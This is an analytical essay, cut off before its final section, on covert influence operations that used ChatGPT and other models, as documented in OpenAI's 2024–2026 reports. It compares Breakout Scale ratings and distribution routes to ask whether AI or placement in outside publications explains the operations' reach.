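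Larger publications have made the same mistake. In 2025, Business Insider and Wired removed articles that had appeared under the name Margaux Blanchard and were probably AI-generated, Сизов notes, although it was unclear who was behind them. Getting an invented author past an editor therefore does not require a state or a professional influence contractor. This makes the Iranian placements less surprising and suggests that editors often take a writer's identity on trust when the article is acceptable.

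Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, said that members of the site's community already accused one another of being bots or fake accounts when they disagreed, and that a campaign like this would make the accusations worse. If he is right, the operation may have done more harm to the site when OpenAI exposed it than while its posts went largely unnoticed. Counting articles would not measure that harm, and it is not clear that the operators intended it.

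### The same operators' comments

The social media comments from the Bogus Bylines operators drew relatively few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk. When an operation has no breakout, Category 2 means its material appeared on several platforms but stayed among its own accounts.

The public hardly reacted to either the articles or the comments, but the articles were rated Category 4 and the comments Category 2 because outside publications carried the articles. An article counts as having spread beyond the operation's own accounts once an editor accepts it, even if nobody reads it, while a comment gets no credit on the scale until someone responds to it. The ratings therefore reflect the operators' success with editors and failure with social media users. That contrast bears on whether AI or the choice of outlet accounts for the articles' wider reach.

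The articles may have had more readers than the reactions suggest, because people often read a column without commenting on it. People also read comments without replying, but OpenAI found that the comments had few views, so a large silent audience for them is unlikely. No view counts are public for the articles.

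## What OpenAI's earlier reports found, 2024 to August 2026

Between May 2024 and August 2026, OpenAI published eight reports describing about 30 influence operations and similar networks, and it placed nearly all of them on the Breakout Scale. Most drew almost no reaction from real people, but three reached Category 4 before Bogus Bylines did, all by getting articles into news outlets.

### 2024: more text, few readers

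The May 2024 report covered five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and OpenAI put none of them above Category 2. They included two that were already well known, the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage and Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates the websites of real news organisations. The operators used ChatGPT to write comments and articles, translate, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and fix code. Some also used it to write replies to their own posts so that the posts would look popular. All five also used material that people had written themselves or copied from elsewhere.

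OpenAI thought its models had helped the operators produce more text, with fewer language mistakes, than they could have managed alone. This claim is stronger than the company's October 2026 remark about easier workflows. But OpenAI did not find that the extra text had brought any of the five operations a meaningfully larger audience.

Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, explained why in remarks quoted by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. He said AI can raise an operation's output and improve its translations, but operators will still struggle if they lack "the distribution systems" to get the material credibly before an audience. If he is right, poor distribution held these operations back rather than a shortage of text, and posting more comments, or more fluent ones, will not help accounts that nobody follows. He also warned that operations that had failed for years could suddenly break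 out if nobody was looking for them.

A2Z, described in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024), is the clearest example of the problem. The operation originated in the United States and mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan. Its operators connected their own software to OpenAI's models, which wrote profiles for fake accounts, analysed other people's posts, and drafted and proofread replies in at least eleven languages. OpenAI found about 150 accounts on X and Facebook, and judged that an operation of this size would probably have needed a large team before AI. Yet the most popular X account it identified had 222 followers, and no Facebook post it saw had more than 36 reactions.

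OpenAI cut A2Z off in early June 2024, and the accounts it had identified stopped posting. Some resumed in late August, with a few posts that looked AI-written but did not come from OpenAI's models. This interruption is the closest these reports come to measuring AI's added contribution, which is the difference between what an operation achieved with AI and what it would have achieved without it. The pause suggests that the operators could not keep up their output by hand. They may also have stopped out of caution, since OpenAI had passed information about them to other companies. In either case, ChatGPT had contributed to A2Z's output, but the operation had very little reach.

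A Rwandan network in the same report posted thousands of comments on X supporting the ruling party before the country's 2024 elections, and its hashtags sometimes entered the national top ten. But the party's official account, with more than 300,000 followers, repeatedly used one of the same hashtags, so OpenAI could not tell how much the generated comments had mattered. It called the network "potentially" Category 2.

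The item that spread furthest in OpenAI's October 2024 report was a hoax. An X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll whose ChatGPT credits had run out, but OpenAI found that its models could not have produced the message, which was not valid code. The original post drew five reposts and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. OpenAI placed the hoax at the upper end of Category 3 and thought it had succeeded partly because people liked the idea that Russian trolls are human and inept.

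### The first Category 4

Sponsored Discontent, which probably originated in China, is the earliest clear exception to this pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to translate publicly available Chinese-language articles into Spanish and expand them. The resulting articles criticised the United States over subjects such as homelessness, drugs and political violence. News sites often published them the day ChatGPT produced them. OpenAI listed 19 headlines from eight outlets, including La República in Peru, El Universal in Mexico and Expreso in Ecuador. It rated the operation Category 4 because these sites were widely read, though it could not establish how many people had read the articles.

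The operators may have paid for this coverage. One article was labelled "patrocinado" (sponsored), and the operators had ChatGPT translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. Payment would weaken the case for a Category 4 rating, as it would for Dark Clark's press coverage, but there is direct evidence of payment for only some of the articles, and editors may have chosen others freely. OpenAI based its rating on the size of an outlet's readership, which is not one of Nimmo's conditions for Category 4.

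ChatGPT clearly made the articles quicker to produce, and it let people who wrote their prompts in Chinese supply newspapers with Spanish text. It did not do the same for the operators' short comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Chinese Communist Party's school. Fake accounts posted these comments on X, where hardly anyone reacted. Bogus Bylines showed the same gap between articles and comments 20 months later.

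### Engagement that shrank on inspection

Several operations in the 2025 reports looked more popular than they were. Before Ghana's election in December 2024, an operation linked to a commercial firm ran a website and social media accounts for a supposed youth group, Empowering Ghana. Many of its Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments. But the operators were generating comments in sets of 30, and OpenAI sometimes found a whole set under one post, so it estimated that most posts had drawn at most two real comments. The Instagram account had about 900,000 followers, but 54% of them also followed one account about Australian legislation, an unlikely overlap for people interested in Ghanaian politics. The group's X account had 1,535 followers.

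Sneer Review, a probable Chinese operation that OpenAI described in June 2025, presented the same problem. Two of its TikTok videos together had 25,000 likes, and posts by its main X account typically had about 10,000 views. One video falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. The video showed 199 comments, and the operators had generated 220. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3 if the likes and views were real, and said it would lower the rating if they were mostly fake.

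The operators of Sneer Review, a Chinese operation, also had ChatGPT write what seemed to be an internal performance review. It set out timelines, target platforms and routine tasks, starting with logging in to each account to check that it worked. OpenAI found that the accounts' public behaviour closely matched the review. Dark Clark's reports to a superior were therefore not a new use of ChatGPT. They were harder to verify, though, because they claimed results, which are easier to inflate than procedures that investigators can observe.

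In an operation OpenAI called High Five, Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to write comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and to write pitches describing the campaign, probably for clients. The operation posted many of the comments under videos on five TikTok channels it ran. The videos had from under 100 to over a million views, but none of the comments OpenAI found drew more than nine reactions. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2 and warned that so many fake comments made the view counts unreliable.

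Stop News, a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company, is the best evidence that a rating can be wrong. In 2024 OpenAI placed it in Category 3, largely because its fake news sites seemed to have "information partnerships" with real organisations, including a school in Wales and a church in Yorkshire, which had notices of the partnerships on their own websites. VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to add text to the organisations' websites without the administrators' knowledge. In October 2025 OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2.

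It took outside researchers to establish that the apparent responses from real people were more of the operation's own material. Dark Clark's rating also depends on inferring that real people responded, in this case that schools in Peru acted on the operators' emails.

By the time of the downgrade, Stop News had returned with short videos in which an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia's role in Africa. ChatGPT wrote scripts for some of them, and other companies' tools made the pictures. The more elaborate production brought some views but little other engagement. The operation's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The operation's 50 YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views each, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared them or that the press had cited them.

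### Two more operations in real outlets

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) added two operations at the low end of Category 4. One, Trolling Stone, defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Its users, in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably other countries, had ChatGPT translate articles into Argentine Spanish and write comments for fake accounts. Some comments, posted under music stories from the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone, attacked the magazine, which had reported on Rudnev. The operation's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but regional news outlets in Argentina appear to have published some of its articles. OpenAI could not find out how the operators had submitted the articles or why the outlets had accepted them.

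The other, No Bell, is the closest forerunner of Bogus Bylines. A user who was probably in Russia had ChatGPT write long articles about African politics, sometimes following a manager's corrections in Russian, and African news sites published them. Many appeared under the fake byline "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in the university's library or in Norway's national research database, and the author photo matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI found the name on 53 articles, including one in the Sunday Independent, a South African newspaper, but did not say how many of them the user had written with ChatGPT.

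One of No Bell's articles casts some doubt on how much polish matters to editors. The user sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In this article, someone had deleted the dashes from ChatGPT's text and left it garbled, yet a Ghanaian site published it, even though the author was a stranger. Other outlets may have higher standards.

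The Fish Food operation, which OpenAI rated at the top of Category 3, allows a rare comparison of posts that differed mainly in who published them. Its operators wrote material for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, and for accounts with no declared link to it. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. Their views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, on an account with over 600,000 followers.

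The same model and prompt had produced tweets whose audiences differed by a factor of more than 2,600. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts probably explained this difference better than the use of AI did. Because all six tweets were written by AI, the comparison does not show whether tweets written by a person would have done better or worse on the same accounts.

The February report also described a Chinese effort that OpenAI did not rate. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, evidently using other tools or people. OpenAI found matching memes and hashtags online, but almost all of them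 were ignored.

The same user's reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. One report recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had more than 300 shares or comments, and an operator has little reason to invent such a poor result. Other reports claimed more direct effects. Operators said they had filed thousands of false complaints to get a dissident's X account restricted, and had posed as US immigration officials to frighten another dissident. X had restricted the first dissident's account by November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm why.

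### The summer before Dark Clark

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns from the People's Republic of China (PRC). The operators of the first, Data Center Bandwagon, probably worked for a private technology company whose clients included provincial governments. They used ChatGPT to produce comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills, and to edit reports on their work. The second, Tech and Tariffs, criticised American technology policy, and accounts connected to it falsely claimed that hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data.

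OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in Category 1. It did not rate Data Center Bandwagon separately but found no meaningful breakout. Both campaigns attacked OpenAI and the data centres it relies on, so the company had a commercial reason to make them sound dangerous. Its finding that they had little reach is more believable for that reason.

The International Burke Institute, the front organization that OpenAI exposed in August, reached the lower end of Category 3. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts, not for the largely copied articles on its website. One operator also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States and other countries. Brandt notes that Meta found the operators had tried to place fake research papers by invented authors on real academic sites.

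This case also provides unusually good evidence of how ChatGPT affected fluency. Brandt writes that AI let the operators promote the institute without the language mistakes that used to give such campaigns away. That seems true of the posts, but mistakes remained elsewhere. The website, whose articles did not come from OpenAI's models, mentioned a "Svetofor coalition", and the profile of one supposedly American Telegram channel advertised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The more fluent posts still drew few views. OpenAI thought the institution behind them mattered more than the audience they had reached.

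### The earlier cases compared

The table lists the cases in date order. The origins are OpenAI's judgements, and many are only probable. Two of the networks listed, Bet Bot and Tort Report, were not trying to sway opinion in the usual sense, but OpenAI rated them too.

| Report | Operation and origin | Use of ChatGPT | Distribution route | Engagement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar, Russia | Comments, code | Telegram accounts | No substantial audience | 2 or lower |
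| May 2024 | Doppelganger, Russia | Comments, translated articles | Fake accounts, own websites | No substantial audience | 2 or lower |
| May 2024 | Spamouflage, China | Posts, research, code | Fake accounts, blogs | No substantial audience | 2 or lower |
| May 2024 | International Union of Virtual Media, Iran | Articles, headlines | Own website | No substantial audience | 2 or lower |
| May 2024 | Zero Zeno, Israel | Articles, comments | Fake accounts, own websites | No substantial audience | 2 or lower |
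| Oct 2024 | "Russian troll" hoax, US | Earlier replies, not the hoax | One X account | 3 likes; posts about it spread 1,000 times further | Upper 3 |
| Oct 2024 | Stop News, Russia | Articles, comments, images | Own websites, fake accounts | 2,100 followers on Facebook and Instagram | 3, later 2 |
| Oct 2024 | A2Z, US | Profiles, replies | Fake accounts | 222 followers at most on X | Top of 2 |
| Oct 2024 | STORM-2035, Iran | Articles, comments | Own websites, fake accounts | Few or no reactions | Low 2 |
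| Oct 2024 | Bet Bot, via an Israeli start-up | Sports comments, gambling messages | Fake accounts | Very few followers | 2 |
| Oct 2024 | Election network, Rwanda | Comments | X accounts | Single-digit reactions | Possibly 2 |
| Oct 2024 | Corrupt Comment, origin not given | Attacks on a Russian opposition group | Fake accounts | Mostly no followers | 1 |
| Oct 2024 | Tort Report, Vietnamese-language | Complaints about independent media | Reports to platforms | No posts removed | 1 |
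| Feb 2025 | Sponsored Discontent, China | Articles, comments | Outside publications, fake accounts | Unknown for articles, minimal for comments | 4 |
| Feb 2025 | Linked Iranian operations | Articles, tweets | Own websites, X accounts | 157 followers on one site's X account | Low 2 |
| Feb 2025 | Empowering Ghana, commercial firm | Articles, comments | Own website, fake accounts | About 0–2 real comments per Instagram post | 2 |
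| June 2025 | Sneer Review, China | Comments, performance review | Fake accounts | 25,000 likes on two videos, perhaps fake | Low 3 if real |
| June 2025 | High Five, Philippines | Comments, sales pitches | TikTok channels, fake accounts | Under 100 to over 1 million views per video | 2 |
| June 2025 | VAGue Focus, China | Posts, profiles, messages | Fake accounts | 17,000 followers on a probably hijacked account | Low 2 |
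| June 2025 | Helgoland Bite, Russia | German-language posts | Telegram channel, X account | 1,755 and 27,000 followers | Upper 2 |
| June 2025 | Uncle Spam, China | Comments, profile pictures | Fake accounts | Few or no reactions | 2 |
| June 2025 | STORM-2035 again, Iran | Tweets | Fake accounts | 150–350 views, no likes | 1 |
| Oct 2025 | Stop News again, Russia | Articles, video scripts | Own websites, video channels | 172 X followers; top video 63,300 views | 2 |
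| Oct 2025 | Nine—emdash Line, China | Posts, growth advice | Fake accounts | Minimal or none | 2 |
| Feb 2026 | Trolling Stone, several countries | Articles, comments | Fake news pages, outside publications | Single-digit reactions on Facebook | Low 4 |
| Feb 2026 | No Bell, Russia | Articles, posts | Outside publications, fake news pages | 3,000 followers on one page | Low 4 |
| Feb 2026 | Fish Food, Russia | Posts, business proposals | Rybar channels, other accounts | 57 to 150,000 views in one batch | Top of 3 |
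| Feb 2026 | "Cyber special operations", China | Status reports | Thousands of accounts, by the user's account | Under 0.3% of posts passed 300 shares or comments | Not rated |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon, China | Comments, images, work reports | Fake accounts | No meaningful breakout | Not rated |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs, China | Comments, cartoons | Fake accounts | Little or none | 1 |
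| Aug 2026 | International Burke Institute, Russia | Promotional posts, logos | Own website, social media accounts | 10,000–20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Low 3 |

### Whether the October operations went further

The table contains 29 ratings, counting Stop News at its revised level. Twenty-two are Category 2 or lower, four are Category 3 and three are Category 4. None is Category 5, which agrees with Bot Mutiny's statement that Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. If its rating is correct, Dark Clark went further on the Breakout Scale than any earlier case OpenAI rated.

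Sponsored Discontent reached Category 4 in February 2025, and Trolling Stone and No Bell did so a year later. Of the two October operations, the Iranian one, Bogus Bylines, therefore did not reach a higher category than all earlier operations.

Bogus Bylines might still have gone further within Category 4. Its nearly 100 articles outnumber the 53 under Godsin's name and the 19 that OpenAI listed for Sponsored Discontent. But OpenAI counted them differently. The 19 are articles that it matched to text from ChatGPT, the 53 came from a search for a name, and the total for Bogus Bylines includes republished pieces. El Universal and La República are national newspapers, and either probably has far more readers than the small Florida weekly that ran an Ervin Hoskins column. Bogus Bylines probably placed the most articles, but Sponsored Discontent may have reached the most people.

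The most-viewed Fish Food tweet had over 150,000 views, and one High Five video had over a million, though some of those may have been fake. No comparable figure is public for any Dark Clark recording or Bogus Bylines article. These two October operations may have had larger audiences, but no public figures support the claim that they did.

OpenAI did not rate China's "cyber special operations", so Dark Clark ranks first only among the cases that OpenAI chose to rate. The Chinese programme might qualify for Nimmo's Category 6, which covers concrete action in response to an operation, if false complaints caused the restriction of a dissident's account.

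Reach also did not rise steadily as the models improved. The highest category in each report, after the Stop News revision, was 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 4, 1 and 3, and then 5 in October 2026. If better AI writing were the main reason operations spread further, there would probably be a clearer upward trend. But the sample is small and includes only operations that OpenAI caught and decided to publish.

### How OpenAI's account of AI's role changed

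OpenAI's view of how much AI helped operators build audiences barely changed. In October 2024 it said it had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in their ability to build viral audiences with its models. A year later it said operators were adding AI to their existing ways of working, not designing new ones around it. It said that Nine—emdash Line, a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT for research as well as posts, had gained convenience but not necessarily capability. By August 2026 it was describing AI as a supporting tool in the Burke Institute campaign. Its October remark that AI made some workflows easier is consistent with these earlier assessments.

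This conclusion serves OpenAI's interests because the company sells ChatGPT, but there are some outside checks on it. Anyone can look up a public account's follower count, and VIGINUM's research on Stop News led to a lower estimate of reach than OpenAI's own. Brandt, who does not work for OpenAI, reached a similar view of the Burke Institute case, writing that AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" such operations.

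The kind of work OpenAI described did change. The 2024 reports dealt mostly with comments and articles, and with the volume of text that AI made possible. Reports from 2025 onwards gave more space to performance reviews, sales pitches, staff instructions and status updates. Operators may have started using ChatGPT for more office work, or investigators may have become more interested in that work because it revealed so much about the operations.

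OpenAI also reported more operators using several companies' models. In 2024 A2Z depended so heavily on OpenAI that one ban silenced its accounts for weeks. By February 2026 the No Bell user was moving images between ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Chinese police reports described models running on the operators' own computers, where no AI company could see or block their requests. A ban now probably does less damage than it did to A2Z, and ChatGPT records may show a smaller part of what operators do with AI.

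## Whether AI or the route to the audience explains the wider reach

In October 2026 OpenAI charted the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed over two and a half years. It sorted them by category on the Breakout Scale and by distribution route, the main channel an operation uses to try to reach people. The routes were social media, the operation's own website and outside publications. OpenAI concluded that operations that got material into real news outlets tended to spread further than those that relied on fake accounts.

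The table below is a similar tally compiled from OpenAI's individual case reports. It counts each case once, under the route that earned its highest rating. It leaves out the two unrated campaigns and Tort Report, whose operators sent complaints to platforms and did not address the public. The total is 30, as in OpenAI's chart, but OpenAI's list probably differs a little because this table counts Stop News and STORM-2035 twice, since both returned.

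| Distribution route | Category 1 or 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media only | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Own website, usually with social media accounts | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside publications | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

All five operations that got into outside publications are in Category 4 or 5, and none of the other 25 is above Category 3. Dark Clark is hard to place because its operators also ran a think tank and circulated recordings online, and their most successful episode began with emails to schools. It appears under outside publications because its rating depends on press coverage.

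OpenAI's explanation predates the October cases. In May 2024, its investigator Ben Nimmo argued, in the remarks that KQED quoted, that AI does not solve the problem of distribution. At that point OpenAI had not rated any operation above Category 2.

Some press coverage gave AI a larger role. The Straits Times presented the October report as an example of how easily state actors can exploit widely available AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Iran spread anti-Israel, US disinformation to global media through fake journalists, OpenAI says*, Greyman-Kennard (2026) wrote that OpenAI itself said AI gave operators greater scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial ability. If that paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI thinks both that AI improved the operators' work and that the route to the audience determined its reach. These views are compatible, because operators need outlets to publish their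 articles and most outlets want good writing.

### Comparing articles with comments

Bogus Bylines is the best test of whether the route to the audience matters, because the same Iranian operators used ChatGPT for both articles and comments. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. Neither AI alone nor the operators' skill can explain that difference. Skill is harder to rule out when comparing different groups, since more capable operators may choose better routes. Sponsored Discontent, the Chinese operation that placed articles in Latin American newspapers, had the same gap between its articles and its comments.

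This comparison does not fully control for effort. The operators worked on long articles and addressed pitches to editors but ordered comments in batches, so the extra care may partly explain why the articles reached a wider audience. A better test would compare the same articles on an outside site and on one the operators owned. The closest substitute is three earlier Iranian efforts that published AI-assisted articles on their own websites, none of which OpenAI rated above Category 2. Different people may have run them, but they suggest that publishing in article form is not enough to reach a wide audience.

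Both sides of the Bogus Bylines comparison involved AI, so the comparison is evidence that the route to the audience mattered, but it cannot measure what AI added. Clemson researcher Darren Linvill told NPR that AI-assisted language helped the Iranians get published by legitimate outlets. If he is right, AI also contributed to the reach the articles gained through those outlets.

Suppose, for illustration, that editors accept one in ten pitches written in fluent English and one in fifty written in clumsy English. An operation that sends 500 pitches would then place 50 articles with ChatGPT's help and 10 without it. AI would account for four-fifths of the articles, but the operation would get the same Category 4 rating either way, because a single article in a mainstream outlet is enough. The number of pitches that editors turned down would be a useful start on the real calculation, but none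 of the reporters gives it.

### Dark Clark and other false fronts

ChatGPT can explain less of Dark Clark's reach, since the Russian operators used it mainly for reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny. A report written after schools in Lima had held their events could not have caused them. The operators also used ChatGPT for audio scripts, so it may have contributed to the recording that Bolivia's government denied. But the Category 5 rating seems to depend mainly on the Polish politician's reaction to the Peruvian story, so Dark Clark would probably have received the same rating without the recordings.

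AI could still have helped indirectly by giving the operators more time for emails and forgeries. They may also have used another company's model for the emails. No public evidence supports either possibility, and an operator who can write Spanish does not need much time to email a school.

An elaborate false front does not explain the difference in reach either. The International Burke Institute had a website, a list of supposed experts and its own index of national "sovereignty", and OpenAI said it had never before disrupted a Russian operation that went to such lengths. Yet the campaign reached only the low end of Category 3. Dark Clark also had an elaborate front, the Social Research Center, but in the Peruvian episode the operators relied instead on the borrowed authority of a real education directorate and on a subject that newspapers were willing to cover.

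Stop News, the Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, reverses the Bogus Bylines comparison because its operators used AI in a more complicated way but relied on much the same route to their audience. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), they had ChatGPT write a Russian video script, divided it into two-sentence pieces and asked for a prompt for each, apparently to enter into another company's video generator. ChatGPT then translated the script into French. The 56 videos on the operation's TikTok channel averaged only 105 likes each, and OpenAI's revised rating is Category 2.

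The French caption on one of those videos contained a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI thought someone had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it. Operators who do not know a language well can introduce errors into a model's fluent text without noticing.

### How the scale rewards press coverage

The clean split between routes results partly from how Nimmo defined the categories. Category 4 requires mainstream media to report or embed an operation's material, so an operator who places an article in such an outlet meets the condition at once, however few people read it. A fake account can attract a large audience on its own platform and still remain in Category 2. One video from the Philippine operation High Five had over a million views, some of them possibly fake, yet OpenAI rated High Five below an operation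 that placed a column in a Florida weekly.

An operation that tries to place articles in outside publications and fails is also unlikely to be listed under that route. If every editor had rejected the Iranian pitches, OpenAI would have had no articles to find, and Bogus Bylines would have entered the chart as a social media operation in Category 2. The failed pitches would then have counted against social media instead of outside publication. The Burke Institute's operators, for instance, also tried to plant papers on academic sites, as Brandt notes, but the chart would still naturally list the operation under its own website.

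A fairer test would sort operations by the route their operators tried. OpenAI is unusually well placed to do this because it can see requests for pitches whether or not an editor later accepts the pitches. If half the operations that asked ChatGPT for pitches never got anything published, the route's advantage would look much smaller.

The result is only partly circular. Journalists can report on or embed a fake account's post without anyone pitching it to them, and an operation's own website can fool a newspaper. Either would put an operation in Category 4, but neither seems to have raised any of the 25 cases in OpenAI's sample that relied on social media or their own websites to that level. It is therefore a real finding that fake accounts rarely attract the press by themselves, even though press placement leads to a high category almost by definition.

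Finding out whether the outside route also reaches more people would require the same measure for every operation, such as the number of people who opened an article or watched a video. For some operations, OpenAI's only indication of page views is the outlet's general popularity, and the public figures for Bogus Bylines are mostly follower counts.

### What 30 cases can support

Thirty cases are few, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. If the five highest ratings had fallen at random among the 30 cases, the probability that all of them would go to the five outside-publication cases would be one in 142,506. But this calculation assumes that an operation's route and its rating are independent, which the definition of Category 4 rules out, so it is not evidence that the route caused the reach.

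Five successful cases are too few to separate the effect of the route to the audience from the effects of subject, language or money. Sponsored Discontent's operators paid for at least some of their coverage, and three of the five operations had much of their success in Latin America. Newspapers there may have been easier to deceive, or the operators may have tried harder there. Either could account for much of the pattern in so small a sample.

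Every operation in the sample used ChatGPT, so the chart has no comparison group that worked without AI. The sample also includes only operations that OpenAI detected and decided to report. It would miss an operation that built a large following on social media with another company's model or without AI, and a few such cases could considerably weaken the conclusion about routes.

Articles may also be easier to detect. An article under an invented name is easy to find with a search engine, and one discovery leads to others under the same name. A comment in a private group, or one that the operator reworded before posting, is much harder to match to a request in ChatGPT. OpenAI may therefore be missing more of what succeeded on social media than of what succeeded in magazines.

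How long an operation runs also affects its rating. An operation that OpenAI bans within weeks has little chance to reach anyone by any route, whereas the Bogus Bylines articles appeared over about 15 months. If the operations that placed articles also tended to last longer before a ban, some of their wider reach came from having more time.

Operators' use of several models also obscures how much AI each operation used. The chart shows each operation's route and reach, but not how much of the work AI did. In OpenAI's records, an operation that got a logo from ChatGPT and all its articles from another model would look like one that hardly used AI. Researchers cannot compare how AI and the route affected reach unless they can measure both.

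### OpenAI as investigator and vendor

OpenAI investigates the misuse of a product it sells. Evidence that ChatGPT made propaganda more effective could damage the company's reputation and encourage regulation, so OpenAI has a reason to play down AI's role. It has often been quick to reassure readers. In May 2024 it put the words "no significant audience increase due to our services" directly under the title of its announcement. In October 2025 it wrote that it had no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities, and estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them.

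Attributing the wider reach to distribution routes also suits OpenAI, because it shifts attention from the company whose model improved the articles to the editors who accepted them.

OpenAI has reasons to publicise its takedowns too. They show governments and customers that it polices its service, and the October 2025 report set out the company's policy goals, including "democratic AI", before discussing any case. In August 2026 OpenAI pointed out that operators' use of AI can lead to the exposure of a wider operation, which makes a monitored commercial chatbot look useful to investigators. OpenAI found no spread beyond X for Tech and Tariffs, the Chinese campaign against American technology policy, and put it in Category 1. It still wrote that the targeting of a company in "a strategically important industry" should raise concerns.

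OpenAI has different incentives here, because reporting a first Category 5 case draws attention to its investigators, while saying that AI only eased some workflows protects its product. The October assessment did both, so suspicion of OpenAI's motives is not a reliable guide to where the assessment might be wrong.

Investigators also have good reasons, unrelated to sales, to be cautious about impact. Greyman-Kennard quotes OpenAI as saying that both campaigns used "questionable or outright deceitful methodologies" to exaggerate their effectiveness. Repeating the operators' boasts would help them impress their superiors and make the public think foreign propaganda is more powerful than it is.

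### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check OpenAI's account of the route to the audience much more easily than its account of AI's role. Greyman-Kennard published the seven invented names, and The Jerusalem Post found articles under some of them. "Noah Lamington" had written about Israeli politics in International Policy Digest, and "Sophia Gonzalez" about diplomacy in the News Register. Work by "Ericka Feusier" had appeared in Eurasia Review, Common Dreams and the IA Forum. Anyone can repeat the search while the articles remain online.

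Outsiders made similar checks on the International Burke Institute. Brandt notes that its website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where she works, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, denied being a partner. The institute disputed Le Monde's reporting on the case but did not address UNICEF's denial.

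No comparable check exists for the writing. In Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, an article on OpenAI's first batch of cases, Naushad UzZaman of Blackbird.AI said there was no reliable way to detect generated text. UzZaman noted that schools and universities had used detection software to punish students, often because of false results. Even a perfect detector could not show whether an editor would have accepted the operator's own draft.

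Readers therefore have to trust OpenAI on the point where its commercial interest is strongest. OpenAI could reduce the need for that trust by giving independent researchers the drafts, prompts and published articles from a few closed cases. The researchers could then judge how much difference ChatGPT made, without OpenAI releasing its users' records to the public.

### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, faces the same conflict of interest but describes AI's contribution in stronger terms, at least for hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations. According to WDBO, an American radio station, the nine influence cases came from Russia, Iran, Turkey and countries in the Persian Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. Some groups created hundreds of social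 media accounts that looked like ordinary people's and used them to amplify a single political view over a week.

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that propagandists working for the Iranian state used Claude to help set out the principles behind their campaigns and organise the funeral of the country's Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to produce articles. The Iranian work resembles Dark Clark's paperwork because it served the organisation behind the propaganda more than it supplied text to the public. DiResta, whose article appeared three days before OpenAI's October report, argues that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether the campaigns affect public opinion.

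In the hacking section of its report, Anthropic tries to measure "uplift", or how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. This is nearly the same idea as AI's added contribution. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and found a great deal in some cases. For example, one group of criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations' systems, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

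That result does not easily apply to propaganda. A theft is complete once the software has copied the data, so faster software means more theft. An influence operation also needs an editor to accept an article or a reader to share a post. Bogus Bylines produced comments quickly and in large numbers, but hardly anyone reacted to them. A measure of uplift for influence operations would have to include what happened after the operators published.

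Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Like OpenAI's cases, they therefore cannot be used to estimate how often AI-assisted propaganda succeeds. Researchers also cannot simply add the two companies' cases together, because the same people may appear in both sets, as the actor behind A2Z did.

An AI company may also stop an influence operation before there is any evidence of how far it would have spread. WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that it may see an operation on Claude "while the operation is still being built".

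### The case for routine reporting

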